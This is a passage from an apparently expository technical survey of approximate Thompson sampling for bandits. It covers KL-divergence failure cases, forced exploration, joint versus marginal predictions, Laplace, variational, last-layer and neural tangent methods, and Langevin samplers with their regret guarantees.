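$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ heavily penalizes $Q$ for leaving out models that are plausible under the posterior, and it is infinite if $Q$ gives any of them zero probability. It barely increases when $Q$ puts a little probability on models that are very unlikely under the posterior. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ instead penalizes $Q$ for putting probability on those unlikely models, but it increases only modestly if $Q$ leaves out a group of plausible ones.

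Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, gives an example that translates easily into medicine. Suppose a drug works with probability 3/4 and is sold under two brand names, so either both brands work or neither does. The approximation must treat the brands as independent. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ gives each brand a 3/4 probability of working, so in 3/8 of the draws one brand works and the other doesn't, which is impossible. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ puts all the probability on both brands working. This avoids impossible cases but gives no probability to the drug being useless.

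Popular methods differ in which direction of the KL divergence they control. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior, usually minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, while expectation propagation is based on $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$.

### A wide sampler and a narrow one

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, asked whether regret still grows more slowly than $T$ if the divergence stays below some constant in every round. They begin with a simulation of two actions whose mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The agent's prior favors the worse action, with a mean of 0.9 for that action, a mean of 0.1 for the better one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

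One experiment compares exact Thompson sampling with two versions that sample from a distorted posterior $Q$ instead of the exact posterior $P$. Both versions have the right posterior means, but one multiplies the standard deviations by 4.5 and the other by 0.3. The wide version has $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ of about 2, and the narrow version has $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ of about 1.5. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 runs, both had more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

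In the first round, the exact agent takes the better action with probability 13%, the wide agent with probability 40%, and the narrow agent with probability about 1 in 12,000. The wide agent's early exploration is useful here, but it keeps exploring too much. After 50 tries of each action, it still takes the worse one nearly 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an exact agent with the same data. The narrow agent soon learns that the worse action yields about 0.5. Its belief about the better action hasn't changed, and a draw from that overly narrow belief exceeds 0.5 only about once in 260 rounds. In most runs, it therefore never tries the better action within the 100 rounds.

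Neither agent's regret would grow in proportion to $T$ if the simulation continued, though. The stretched and squeezed distributions both still concentrate around the true averages as data accumulate, and the narrow agent eventually tries the better action. Phan and colleagues had to construct more harmful distributions to get regret proportional to $T$.

### A small error that never goes away

The construction for too much exploration works for every $\alpha>0$ and every error limit, however small. It divides the density of the posterior $P$ by some $r>1$ wherever the truly better action comes out best, and moves the freed probability to models under which the worse action is best. The resulting distribution $Q$ has $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ at most $\ln r$, but an agent sampling from it takes the worse action with probability at least $1-1/r$ in every round.

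If $\ln r=0.1$, that probability is at least 9.5%. With a gap of 0.1 between the actions, the agent loses at least 0.0095 per round, or about 476 over 50,000 rounds. An agent that samples exactly would become sure of the better action and stop making the mistake. When the data have reduced the posterior probability that the worse action is best to one in a million, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is still 0.1, because it averages over models drawn from $P$, and $P$ almost never produces the models to which $Q$ gives too much weight. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ has risen to 1.0, and at one in a trillion it would be 2.3, so a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ would eventually rule this sampler out.

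The construction for too little exploration works for every $\alpha<1$. $Q$ is the posterior restricted to models under which the worse action is best, so the agent always takes that action. If the posterior gives those models total probability $z$, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\ln(1/z)$, which is only 0.105 when $z=0.9$.

Normally this wouldn't last, because the agent would learn that the action's reward is lower than it thought, $z$ would fall, and the divergence would exceed the limit. Phan and colleagues prevent this learning with a prior under which results on the worse action are no evidence about which action is better. For example, a hospital may be unsure how well patients do on standard treatment B, and believe that new treatment A changes the result by an unknown amount unrelated to how well B works. Treating patients with B then gives the hospital information about B but not about the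 difference, so if it starts out 90% sure that A is worse, it stays 90% sure. Exact Thompson sampling would give A to 10% of patients at first and learn whether it is better. The restricted sampler never tries A, so if A is in fact better, every patient gets the worse treatment.

This failure depends more on the prior than the other one does. With $z=0.5$, leaving out the better action requires a divergence of 0.69. Phan and colleagues suspect that regret might grow more slowly than $T$ when the error is below a threshold that depends on the prior, but they could not calculate that threshold for more complicated priors.

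Both constructions also have Bayesian regret proportional to $T$ if the prior gives each action some chance of being the better one. For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, both kinds of failure can occur under the same limit.

### Forced exploration

An agent can guard against too little exploration by occasionally picking an action at random. In round $t$ it does so with probability $p_t$, which must shrink to zero slowly enough that the sum of all the $p_t$ is infinite, as with $p_t=1/t$. Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than $T$ whenever $\alpha\le0$, even if the error limit is very large. The theorem covers any number of actions, under conditions on the rewards and prior that include independent Gaussian beliefs.

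The random choices guarantee that the agent tries every action again and again, so the exact posterior becomes certain of the best one. A limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ then forces the approximation to follow. If the posterior probability of the worse actions is $\delta$ and the limit is $\epsilon$, the sampler can give them a probability of at most about

$$\frac{\epsilon+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\delta)},$$

which goes to zero as $\delta$ does. It goes slowly, however. With a limit of 2, the sampler may still choose a worse action 19% of the time when $\delta$ is one in a million, and 1% of the time when $\delta$ is $10^{-100}$. The theorem gives no rate, and regret could grow almost in proportion to $T$ for a long time.

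Random choices don't help when a sampler explores too much, because the agent already has the data it needs. The posterior is right, but the sampler doesn't follow it. If the agent uses such a sampler in just a tenth of the rounds, regret is proportional to $T$, whatever method it uses in the rest.

Phan and colleagues checked this explanation by swapping data between agents. The narrow sampler's regret dropped significantly when it used data collected by an exact agent, and an exact agent using the narrow sampler's data did about as badly as the narrow sampler. Swapping data made no difference in either direction for the wide sampler. On a problem with 50 related actions, a variational method and ensemble sampling, which acts on one of several randomized models, explored too little, like the narrow sampler. Choosing actions at random with probability $50/t$ in round $t$ reduced their regret.

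Forced exploration uses many rounds when there are many actions. In the neural bandit, which has 1,000 actions, a rate of $1/t$ would give only 11 random choices in 50,000 rounds. Scaling it up to $1000/t$, as the 50-action experiment did, would make about 4,900 choices random, which is a tenth of all rounds and roughly five tries of each action.

### Limiting the error from both sides

The two constructions rely on errors in opposite directions, so one can try to limit both at once. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) does this for linear rewards. It requires one alpha-divergence with $\alpha>1$ and another with $\alpha<0$ to stay below the same limit $\epsilon$, which may be any finite number.

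The reason this works is easiest to see with $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=-1$, where the formula contains $\int p^2/q$ and $\int q^2/p$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives, for every event $E$,

$$\frac{P(E)^2}{1+2\epsilon}\;\le\;Q(E)\;\le\;\sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,P(E)}.$$

Let $\epsilon=1$. If the exact posterior has a 16% chance of producing a model that overrates the best action enough for the agent to try it, the approximation has at least a 0.8% chance. If the posterior has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that favours a bad action, the approximation has at most a 0.17% chance. The lower limit rules out a sampler that never tries the best action, and the upper limit rules out one that keeps taking a bad action after the posterior probability of favouring it has become negligible.

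Huang and colleagues prove that the frequentist regret bound for the widened rule still has its usual order, $d\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms, but its constants can be much worse. In the example, the drop from 16% to 0.8% alone makes the main part of the bound about 19 times larger. They also prove that bounding only one divergence with $\alpha>0$ still allows regret proportional to $T$. In simulations with 10 actions, up to 20 features and up to 1,000 rounds, an agent that kept only the diagonal of a matrix had a regret curve similar to the exact agent's.

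The theorem doesn't cover networks, and many samplers used with networks would not meet its condition. A divergence with $\alpha>1$ is infinite whenever $Q$ gives zero probability to a region where the posterior probability is positive. A sampler stuck on one peak gives zero probability to such regions, and so does an ensemble of ten networks.

Another approach is to reduce the sampling error as data accumulate. In *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024) show that this keeps regret at order $\sqrt T$ in reinforcement learning with Langevin sampling, a noisy form of gradient descent whose samples approximate the posterior. Their conditions allow posteriors with several peaks, including those of some neural networks. But the number of gradient evaluations depends on how hard it is for the sampler to move around the posterior. If the log-likelihood varies by 50 between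 the best and worst models, their general guarantee allows for about $10^{87}$ times as many gradients as the prior alone would need.

### What the failures do and don't establish

Phan and colleagues show that a small divergence does not guarantee low regret, but they say they have not shown low regret to be impossible with a constant error. In both constructions, someone who knows which action is better chooses $Q$ to do as much harm as the limit permits. A real sampler's errors come from its design and may not tend to favour the worse action. Huang and colleagues give the same caution. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists several approximate samplers with proven good regret bounds, each for its own class of problems.

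The positive theorems are hard to apply to networks because checking their conditions requires comparing $Q$ with the exact posterior, which nobody can compute. Even the correct divergence between weight distributions could be misleading. Phan and colleagues prove that the divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the exact ones is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of models, and it can be far smaller. In the neural bandit, the sampler described earlier, which keeps each layer's hidden units in order of their biases, chooses every action with the right probability, yet its $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ is 297 and its $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is infinite.

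### Marginal and joint predictions

Judging an approximation by its predictions therefore makes more sense. A marginal prediction gives the probabilities for one outcome, such as whether the next try of action 37 will give a reward. A joint prediction gives the probabilities for several outcomes together, such as two tries of action 37, or one try each of actions 37 and 38. Evaluations of classifiers usually score only marginal predictions.

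Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show with a simple bandit that this isn't enough. Of 1,000 actions, 999 are fair coin flips and the agent knows it. The last action either always pays or never pays, and both are equally likely. The marginal prediction for every action is 50%. The joint predictions for two tries of the same action are different:

| Action | Both tries pay | Only one pays | Neither pays |
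|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always or never pays | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The best plan is to try the last action once and stay with it if it gives a reward. The expected regret is 0.25, because half the time the agent wastes one round on an action that never gives a reward. Exact Thompson sampling tries the last action with probability 1/2 in each round and has an expected regret of 0.5. An agent that has only the marginal predictions can't tell the last action from the others. If it picks at random until it finds an action that always gives a reward, its expected regret is about 250. Joint predictions over two tries are enough to prevent this.

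The agent can't reduce its uncertainty about the outcome of a coin flip by trying it repeatedly, but trying the last action once removes all uncertainty about it. Marginal predictions mix these two kinds of uncertainty. Russo and colleagues warned about the same confusion, in which the agent draws a plausible outcome instead of a plausible success rate.

Joint predictions also matter across actions. In the example of the treatment sold in ten packagings, separate draws gave the right prediction for each packaging on its own but did not capture that all ten rise or fall together.

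An agent that learns as it goes needs joint predictions even if it is judged only on marginal ones. After the last action yields a reward once, the agent should predict a reward on the next try with 100% probability, while for a coin flip it should still predict 50%. An agent that has stored only "50%" for each can't tell how much to change each prediction. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent updates a fixed set of parameters after each observation, and its later marginal predictions are nearly as good as the exact ones, then those parameters must hold nearly all the information in the data about future outcomes taken together.

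### From joint predictions to regret

Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough for low regret, for a modified version of Thompson sampling with $K$ actions and rewards of 0 or 1. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It imagines $\tau$ outcomes for every action, drawn from its own joint predictions.
2. It draws a set of success rates from the posterior it would have if the imagined outcomes were its only data.
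3. It takes the action with the highest drawn rate.

If the joint predictions are within $\epsilon$ of the exact ones in every round, measured by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, then

$$BR(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K}+\Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T.$$

The square-root term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ term accounts for inaccurate predictions. The $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ term arises because $\tau$ outcomes per action don't quite identify the best action, so the agent aims for one that is slightly worse. The theorem holds for any prior, including one that links the actions, and for any way the agent represents its uncertainty.

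The theorem gives a very weak guarantee for the neural bandit. With 1,000 actions, $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ stays above 1, the largest possible loss per round, until $\tau$ reaches 500,000. Reducing it to 0.01 takes five billion imagined outcomes per action. Step 2 also requires an exact posterior draw, using imagined data, so for a network it is as hard as the original problem. Wen and colleagues suggest using the average of the imagined outcomes as the success rate instead, and conjecture that a similar bound holds. The theorem is useful because it shows that joint predictions contain the information an agent needs, which marginal predictions may lack, as in the coin-flip example.

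Joint predictions also make it possible to compare agents without knowing the exact posterior. One can score each agent by how much probability it gave to the outcomes that occurred, and these scores rank agents in the same order as their divergence from the exact predictions.

### The test on the neural bandit

Osband and colleagues tested the connection with small prediction problems generated by random networks. Each method trains on 1 to 1,000 examples with two inputs each, then predicts either one new label or ten labels together. Its error is the average log ratio of the probability the true network gives the labels to the probability the method gives them. The researchers then used the same methods to draw models for Thompson sampling in a neural bandit.

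*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the test with six methods on the 1,000-action bandit. The correlation between the quality of a method's joint predictions and its performance in the bandit was 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81). For marginal predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21).

The result for marginal predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2021 experiments, the experimenters had tuned each method to predict well, so the marginal errors of the six methods that ran in the bandit were all between 0.128 and 0.130, too close together to explain differences in regret. An agent with very bad marginal predictions would surely do worse, but the experiments didn't include one. A Markov chain sampler had a lower marginal error, 0.122, but it took far too much computation to run in the bandit. The joint errors varied much more,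 from 1.015 to 1.375.

The narrow interval around 0.73 also needs care because the points are repeated runs of six methods with different random seeds, not independent evidence about methods in general. By the usual formula, six independent points with a correlation of 0.73 would give an interval from about 0 to 0.95. The correlation also doesn't show that better joint predictions caused the lower regret, since some other difference between the methods could improve both joint predictions and exploration.

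Still, two findings make coincidence less likely. Joint scores measured on prediction problems with two inputs were related to performance on a bandit with 100 inputs, where nobody had measured those scores. Methods with better joint predictions also tended to perform better on a set of hand-designed reinforcement learning tasks that did not use random networks, while the quality of marginal predictions had no strong relation to performance there.

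## Gaussian approximations and Markov chains over the weights

An agent that can't draw from a network's exact posterior can still follow the Thompson sampling rule by using a simplified distribution over the weights. Some methods replace the posterior with a Gaussian, which is easy to draw from once the agent has its mean and covariance. Others run a short Markov chain before each action and use its final weights.

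### A Gaussian at the peak

The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at the highest point of the posterior. With $U(\theta)=-\ln[P(\theta)P(H\mid\theta)]$ as before, *Fast Approximate Bayesian Contextual Cold Start Learning (FAB-COST)* (2020) gives the recipe:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad \Lambda=\nabla^2U(\hat\theta),\qquad \theta'\sim\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Lambda^{-1}).$$

$\Lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at the peak, so a sharply curved peak gives a narrow Gaussian. For a logistic model with one weight, a standard normal prior, and one success on an action whose feature is 1, the peak is at 0.40 and the curvature is 1.24, which gives a standard deviation of 0.90. The exact posterior has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.91, so the Gaussian fits well after a single observation.

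The accuracy of a Laplace approximation depends on the choice of parameters. Russo and colleagues point out that a Gaussian fits a road segment's average travel time only roughly, because the posterior is skewed. The logarithm of that time has an exactly Gaussian posterior, so a Laplace approximation of the logarithm gives exact draws.

Ordinary network training already looks for $\hat\theta$, so the extra work is in the curvature. In the neural bandit, factoring $\Lambda$ takes 0.15 seconds at a trillion operations a second. The agent must also recompute $\Lambda$ whenever it retrains the network, because $\hat\theta$ changes. People usually build $\Lambda$ from the network's gradients, which takes about 59 billion multiplications for 1,000 distinct actions, or 0.06 seconds at the same speed.

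This is feasible for such a small network, but the Gaussian covers only the peak it is centered on. In the earlier example of a network that computes $|w\cdot x|$, a Laplace approximation around $(1,1)$ predicts a reward of 2 for the action $(1,1)$. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of that prediction is only about 0.14, although a reward of 0 is equally likely under the exact posterior.

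### Treating the weights as independent

The full matrix is infeasible for larger networks, so a common shortcut is to keep one variance per weight. *PG-TS* (2018) describes a Laplace method for logistic bandits that does this. The agent can get the variances in two ways, which fail differently.

Suppose an agent has 30 weights, each with prior variance 1, and has taken one action a hundred times. The action's features are all 1, and the reward noise has variance 1. The action's average reward is the sum of the weights, so the agent knows the sum well but has learned nothing about how any two weights differ. To approximate the posterior with a diagonal Gaussian, it can copy each weight's variance from the exact covariance matrix or invert the diagonal of the precision matrix.

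| Distribution | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference between two weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.01 | 2 |
| Diagonal of the covariance | 29 | 1.9 |
| Diagonal of the precision | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With the covariance version, the agent's draws for an action it has tried a hundred times still have a standard deviation of 5.4, so it will keep exploring as if it had hardly any data. The precision version is overconfident about the difference between two weights, even though the data provide no evidence about that difference.

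Riquelme and colleagues compared the covariance and precision versions on linear bandits with 20 actions and either 15 or 30 weights per action. The covariance version had high regret, which grew with the number of weights, while the precision version did better than the exact posterior. The precision version's overconfidence did no harm there, but it could hurt in a problem where the agent must test unfamiliar combinations.

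Variational inference for a network usually makes the same assumption of independence. The distribution $Q$ gives each weight a mean $m_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[-\ln P(H\mid\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}(Q,\text{prior})=\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)-\ln P(H).$$

Since $\ln P(H)$ doesn't depend on $Q$, this brings $Q$ as close as possible to the posterior $P$, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$. In Bayes by Backprop, each training step draws standard normal numbers $z_i$, sets $\theta_i=m_i+s_iz_i$, computes the gradient on a batch of data, and adjusts $m_i$ and $s_i$. A step takes roughly as long as an ordinary training step. For the neural bandit, the agent stores 15,404 numbers and needs 7,702 random numbers per draw.

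For a linear model, the $Q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ is exactly the precision version in the table. For a neural network, $Q$ also tends to settle on one peak of $P$, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ only modestly penalises missing the others.

### Exact regression on the last layer

Another option is to be exact about a small part of the network. Riquelme and colleagues call their version NeuralLinear:

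1. Train the network on the data as usual.
2. Remove the output layer and treat the outputs of the last hidden layer as a list of features.
3. Fit an exact Bayesian linear regression from these features to the rewards, and draw its weights for Thompson sampling.

Their networks have 100 units in the last hidden layer, and each action has its own regression, so factoring one action's matrix takes about 333,000 operations. The agent updates the regression after each reward but trains the network only every 20 rounds. After each training, it recomputes the features of all past contexts, since the old ones no longer apply.

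The regression treats the features as known. In the neural bandit they depend on 7,600 of the 7,702 weights, so the agent would ignore its uncertainty about nearly the whole network. If the trained network gives two actions the same features, every draw predicts the same reward for both, even if the agent has never tried one of them.

### The 2018 showdown

Before 2018, researchers had mostly judged uncertainty methods on fixed datasets. That year, Riquelme and colleagues turned eight real datasets into contextual bandits and ran more than 50 variants of about a dozen methods, 50 times each. In a typical problem, the actions are the possible labels for an example, and the agent sees only whether its choice was right. All the neural methods used the same network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units.

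Most methods came in three versions, one with settings the experimenters guessed and two with settings tuned on one of the datasets. The table shows the versions with guessed settings. The rank is an average over all the datasets (lower is better), and the other columns give regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random.

| Method | Average rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
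| Exact regression on the inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |
| Exact regression on the last layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |
| Greedy network | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 |
| Alpha-divergence method | 46.6 | 54.2 | 19.3 | 44.3 |

Plain linear regression, without a neural network, had the best average rank, though it did much worse than the last-layer method on Statlog, where the rewards aren't linear in the inputs. Variational inference did worse than a greedy network that didn't represent uncertainty. The alpha-divergence method, which is related to both variational inference and expectation propagation, did even worse.

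Some of these datasets need little exploration, so the ranks partly measure how quickly a method learns to predict. Riquelme and colleagues therefore designed the wheel bandit, in which the context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that when the point is more than $\delta$ from the center, one of them gives about 50. Which one depends on the quarter of the disc. With $\delta=0.95$, only about 10% of contexts are in that outer ring, so an agent can easily settle on the safe action before it finds the large rewards. Greedy networks and their noisier variants mostly settled on the safe action. Last-layer regression had almost ten times less regret.

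Variational inference had worked well on fixed datasets, where a learner has all its data at the start and can train until its uncertainty estimates stop changing. A bandit agent must act on half-trained estimates, and those actions determine what data it gets next. To test whether this caused variational inference to fail on bandit problems, Riquelme and colleagues ran Bayes by Backprop on a linear model, where a formula gives the best independent-weight distribution. More training per step lowered the regret, but never to the level the formula achieved. The difference due to training was far larger than the difference between the formula and the exact posterior, so in that test unfinished training raised regret much more than the assumption of independent weights did.

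Variational inference was also sensitive to tuning. Its regret on Statlog was 12.6% with the guessed settings, 25.3% with settings tuned on Mushroom, and 1.9% with settings tuned on Statlog itself. In practice, an agent can rarely tune on its problem beforehand. Variational inference took 1.3 to 46 times as long as the greedy network, while last-layer regression took 1.4 to 2.4 times as long.

Last-layer regression became the usual recommendation. *Scalable Thompson Sampling via Optimal Transport* (2019) cites it, along with a similar method that greatly improved results on Atari games. The main weakness of last-layer regression is that its features are fixed. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) addresses this by adding information from the gradients of the earlier layers, and still uses the wheel bandit as a test.

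### Neural Thompson Sampling

Gradients can also be used to include the uncertainty of every layer. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the prediction changes by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. Near its trained weights, the network is therefore roughly a linear model whose features are the entries of $g(x)$, and the exact formulas for linear models apply to this approximation.

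Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Thompson Sampling*, turned this into an algorithm. (This Zhang is not the inventor of Feel-Good Thompson sampling.) In each round, the agent computes a variance for every action and draws a reward for it,

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{\lambda}{m}\,g(x)^\top\,\mathbf U^{-1}g(x),\qquad \tilde r(x)\sim\mathcal N\big(f_\theta(x),\,\nu^2\sigma^2(x)\big),$$

then takes the action with the highest drawn reward. Here $m$ is the number of units per hidden layer, and $\nu$ sets the amount of exploration. After seeing the reward, the agent retrains the network with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on moving away from its initial weights. It then adds $g(x)g(x)^\top/m$ to the matrix $\mathbf U$, which starts as $\lambda$ times the identity. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) shows the connection to linear Thompson sampling.

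If the agent draws one number per action, it never has to draw a full set of weights. But separate draws ignore the correlations between actions, like the separate draws for ten packagings of the same drug. Among 1,000 actions with equal uncertainty, the highest independent draw is on average 3.2 standard deviations above its mean. The agent will therefore usually choose some uncertain action over a well-tested one unless the well-tested action leads by more than that. Drawing a single $\delta$ for all the actions would avoid this, but would require factoring $\mathbf U$.

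For the neural bandit, computing 1,000 variances takes 59 billion multiplications a round. That comes to about 50 minutes over the whole run at a trillion multiplications a second, not counting retraining. The matrix has a row for every weight, so the method has the same difficulty with large networks as a full Laplace approximation.

### Testing the guarantee

Zhang and colleagues proved a frequentist regret bound of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is

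$$\tilde d=\frac{\ln\det(\mathbf I+\mathbf H/\lambda)}{\ln(1+TK/\lambda)}.$$

$\mathbf H$ is the neural tangent kernel matrix. It has a row and a column for every action in every round, and each entry measures how similar two actions' gradients are in an infinitely wide network. In a linear model, $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of features. The companion paper on upper confidence bounds, *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), explains why the proofs don't use the number of weights instead. A bound that grew with the number of weights would be useless, since networks usually have far more weights than rounds.

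The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks. One condition requires a width of at least order $T^6K^6L^6$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and another requires roughly $T^{13}L^{24}$. For the neural bandit, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about $10^{49}$ and $10^{72}$ units per layer. The real network has 50, and Zhang and colleagues used 100 in their experiments. They acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the limits of current theory. At the required widths, training barely moves any single weight and the gradients stay close to their initial values, so the theorem describes a linear model with fixed random features and doesn't cover a network that learns its features from the data.

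The theorem also assumes that $\mathbf H$ has no zero eigenvalues, which rules out repeated contexts. The neural bandit offers the same 1,000 actions in every round, so it violates this assumption as stated. A proof that counted each distinct action once might avoid the problem.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is uninformative unless $\tilde d$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$, which is 224 for 50,000 rounds. If trying one action in the neural bandit revealed nothing about any other, $\tilde d$ would be about 650 and the bound about 145,000, nearly three times the number of rounds. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, proved that someone who picks the contexts and the reward function in advance can always make the bound grow in proportion to $T$. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) similarly concludes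 that bounds of this kind are generally trivial when the inputs have more than one dimension, without further restrictions on the contexts.

This criticism concerns the bound, and the algorithm's actual regret could be much lower. If the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix shrink fast enough, $\tilde d$ grows only logarithmically with $T$. Later work often assumes that $\tilde d$ grows slowly. For example, *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) assumes that it grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Deb and colleagues avoid $\tilde d$ with an algorithm that isn't Thompson sampling. It slightly perturbs the network's predictions and chooses an action less often the further its prediction falls below the best one. They prove, again for very wide networks, that its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, it had less regret than the earlier neural methods.

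### Gradient steps plus noise

All the Gaussian methods commit to a shape before they see the data. *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (2022) argues that a Gaussian may fit badly once a model is more complicated than a linear one, and instead runs a Markov chain in each round. One step of the chain is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-h\,\nabla U(\theta)+\sqrt{2h}\,z,$$

where $h$ is the step size and $z$ is a list of fresh standard normal numbers. Without the noise this is gradient descent, which would stop at a peak. With the noise, the chain keeps moving around the peak, and its long-run distribution approaches the posterior as $h$ shrinks.

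For a posterior that is a standard normal distribution, a step of size $h=0.1$ multiplies the distance from the peak by 0.9 and adds noise of variance 0.2. The long-run variance is $0.2/(1-0.9^2)=1.05$, which is 5% too large. With $h=0.01$ the error falls to 0.5%, but the chain needs about ten times as many steps for the influence of its starting point to fade. An accept-or-reject test removes the error, but it requires evaluating the posterior on all the data at every step.

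The gradient also depends on the whole history, but an agent can estimate it from a small random batch and scale it up. Each round needs only a few steps if its chain starts from the last round's sample. For an agent estimating one average from $n$ rewards with noise variance 1, the posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, and one more reward moves its mean by roughly $1/n$. At $n=10{,}000$, the move is 1% of the posterior's width, so a few steps are enough to adjust. A chain that started from the prior would begin about 100 widths away. If each step shrank the distance by a tenth, the chain would take 44 steps to get within one width, and that number would grow with the logarithm of $n$.

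*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) proves that Langevin sampling works for bandits in which each action has its own parameters. The number of steps per round and the batch size can both stay constant, while the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Before acting, the agent adds some Gaussian noise to the sample to widen its distribution. Regret then grows logarithmically with $T$, as it does with exact draws. The proof also accounts for the dependence between successive samples, which arises because each chain starts from the previous sample.

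The sampler's accuracy has to improve as data arrive. In an example by Mazumdar and colleagues, the total variation distance between the sampler and the posterior shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and regret is at least of order $\sqrt T$ instead of logarithmic. In their simulations with Gaussian rewards, the Langevin agents did about as well as exact Thompson sampling. An upper confidence bound algorithm beat both when the prior ranked the actions in the wrong order.

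### One update per reward

The batches come from past rewards, so the agent has to store its history. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, which appeared in 2025 and which its researchers revised in October 2026, removes this requirement with an algorithm called TS-SA. When action $a$ gives its $n$th reward $r$, the agent updates that action's estimate once:

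$$\omega=\theta+h\,\nabla_\theta\ln p_a(r\mid\theta)+\sqrt{2h}\,z,\qquad \theta\leftarrow(1-\gamma_n)\,\theta+\gamma_n\,\omega.$$

The step size $h$ stays fixed and the weight $\gamma_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Before acting, the agent adds Gaussian noise to each estimate, with variance proportional to $1/n$, and takes the action whose noisy estimate is best. For Gaussian rewards, the update without its noise is a running average that gives somewhat more weight to recent rewards. The chain therefore converges to the true parameter, not to a posterior distribution, and exploration comes from the noise the agent adds before acting.

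The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms, which is close to the best possible, but the constants are large. For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the worst-case bound exceeds 700,000, even though the actual regret can't exceed 5,000 if the gap between the actions' mean rewards is 0.5, as in some of the paper's experiments.

The experiments also used a modified algorithm that tried each action several times at the start and then averaged the gradients of several recent rewards instead of using only the newest. With few initial tries or very short averages, regret could grow almost in proportion to $T$. About 20 initial tries per action and averages over about 20 rewards worked well. When the gap between actions was 0.1, TS-SA with these changes and tuned settings had less regret than all the baselines, including tuned versions of exact Thompson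 sampling and of Mazumdar and colleagues' method.

Neither theorem applies to a neural network. Both assume that each action has its own parameters and that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere as a function of the parameters, which gives the posterior a single peak. In a network, all the actions share the weights, and the posterior has many peaks. Starting from the previous sample keeps the work constant when there is one peak, but when there are several it tends to keep the chain on the peak it is already on.

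### Optimism with approximate samples

Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which gives a bonus to models that predict high rewards, has better guarantees than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only with exact draws. In 2025, Anand and Liaw tested whether the bonus still helps when the draws come from a Markov chain. Their linear and logistic problems had 20 or 40 weights and 10,000 rounds, with ten runs of each. They tried the plain Langevin chain, a version with the accept-or-reject test, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and several variants of each.

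On the linear problem with 20 weights, the Langevin chain had a regret of 63 without the bonus, and the version with the test had 61. Exact linear Thompson sampling had a higher regret of 115, possibly because the chains' settings made them explore less. The next table shows the effect of increasing the bonus strength $\lambda$.

| Sampler | No bonus | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
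|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 63 | 63 | 51 | 236 | 613 |
| Langevin with accept-or-reject test | 61 | 63 | 64 | 213 | 528 |

Anand and Liaw conclude that larger bonuses help when the samples are accurate and hurt when sampling noise dominates. These figures support a narrower claim, since only small bonuses helped. The one clear gain, from 63 to 51, is about twice its standard error, but it was the best of 24 comparisons and came from the less accurate of the two samplers. On the logistic problem, adding the bonus to the Langevin chain reduced regret from 203 to 185, but the runs varied by about 40.

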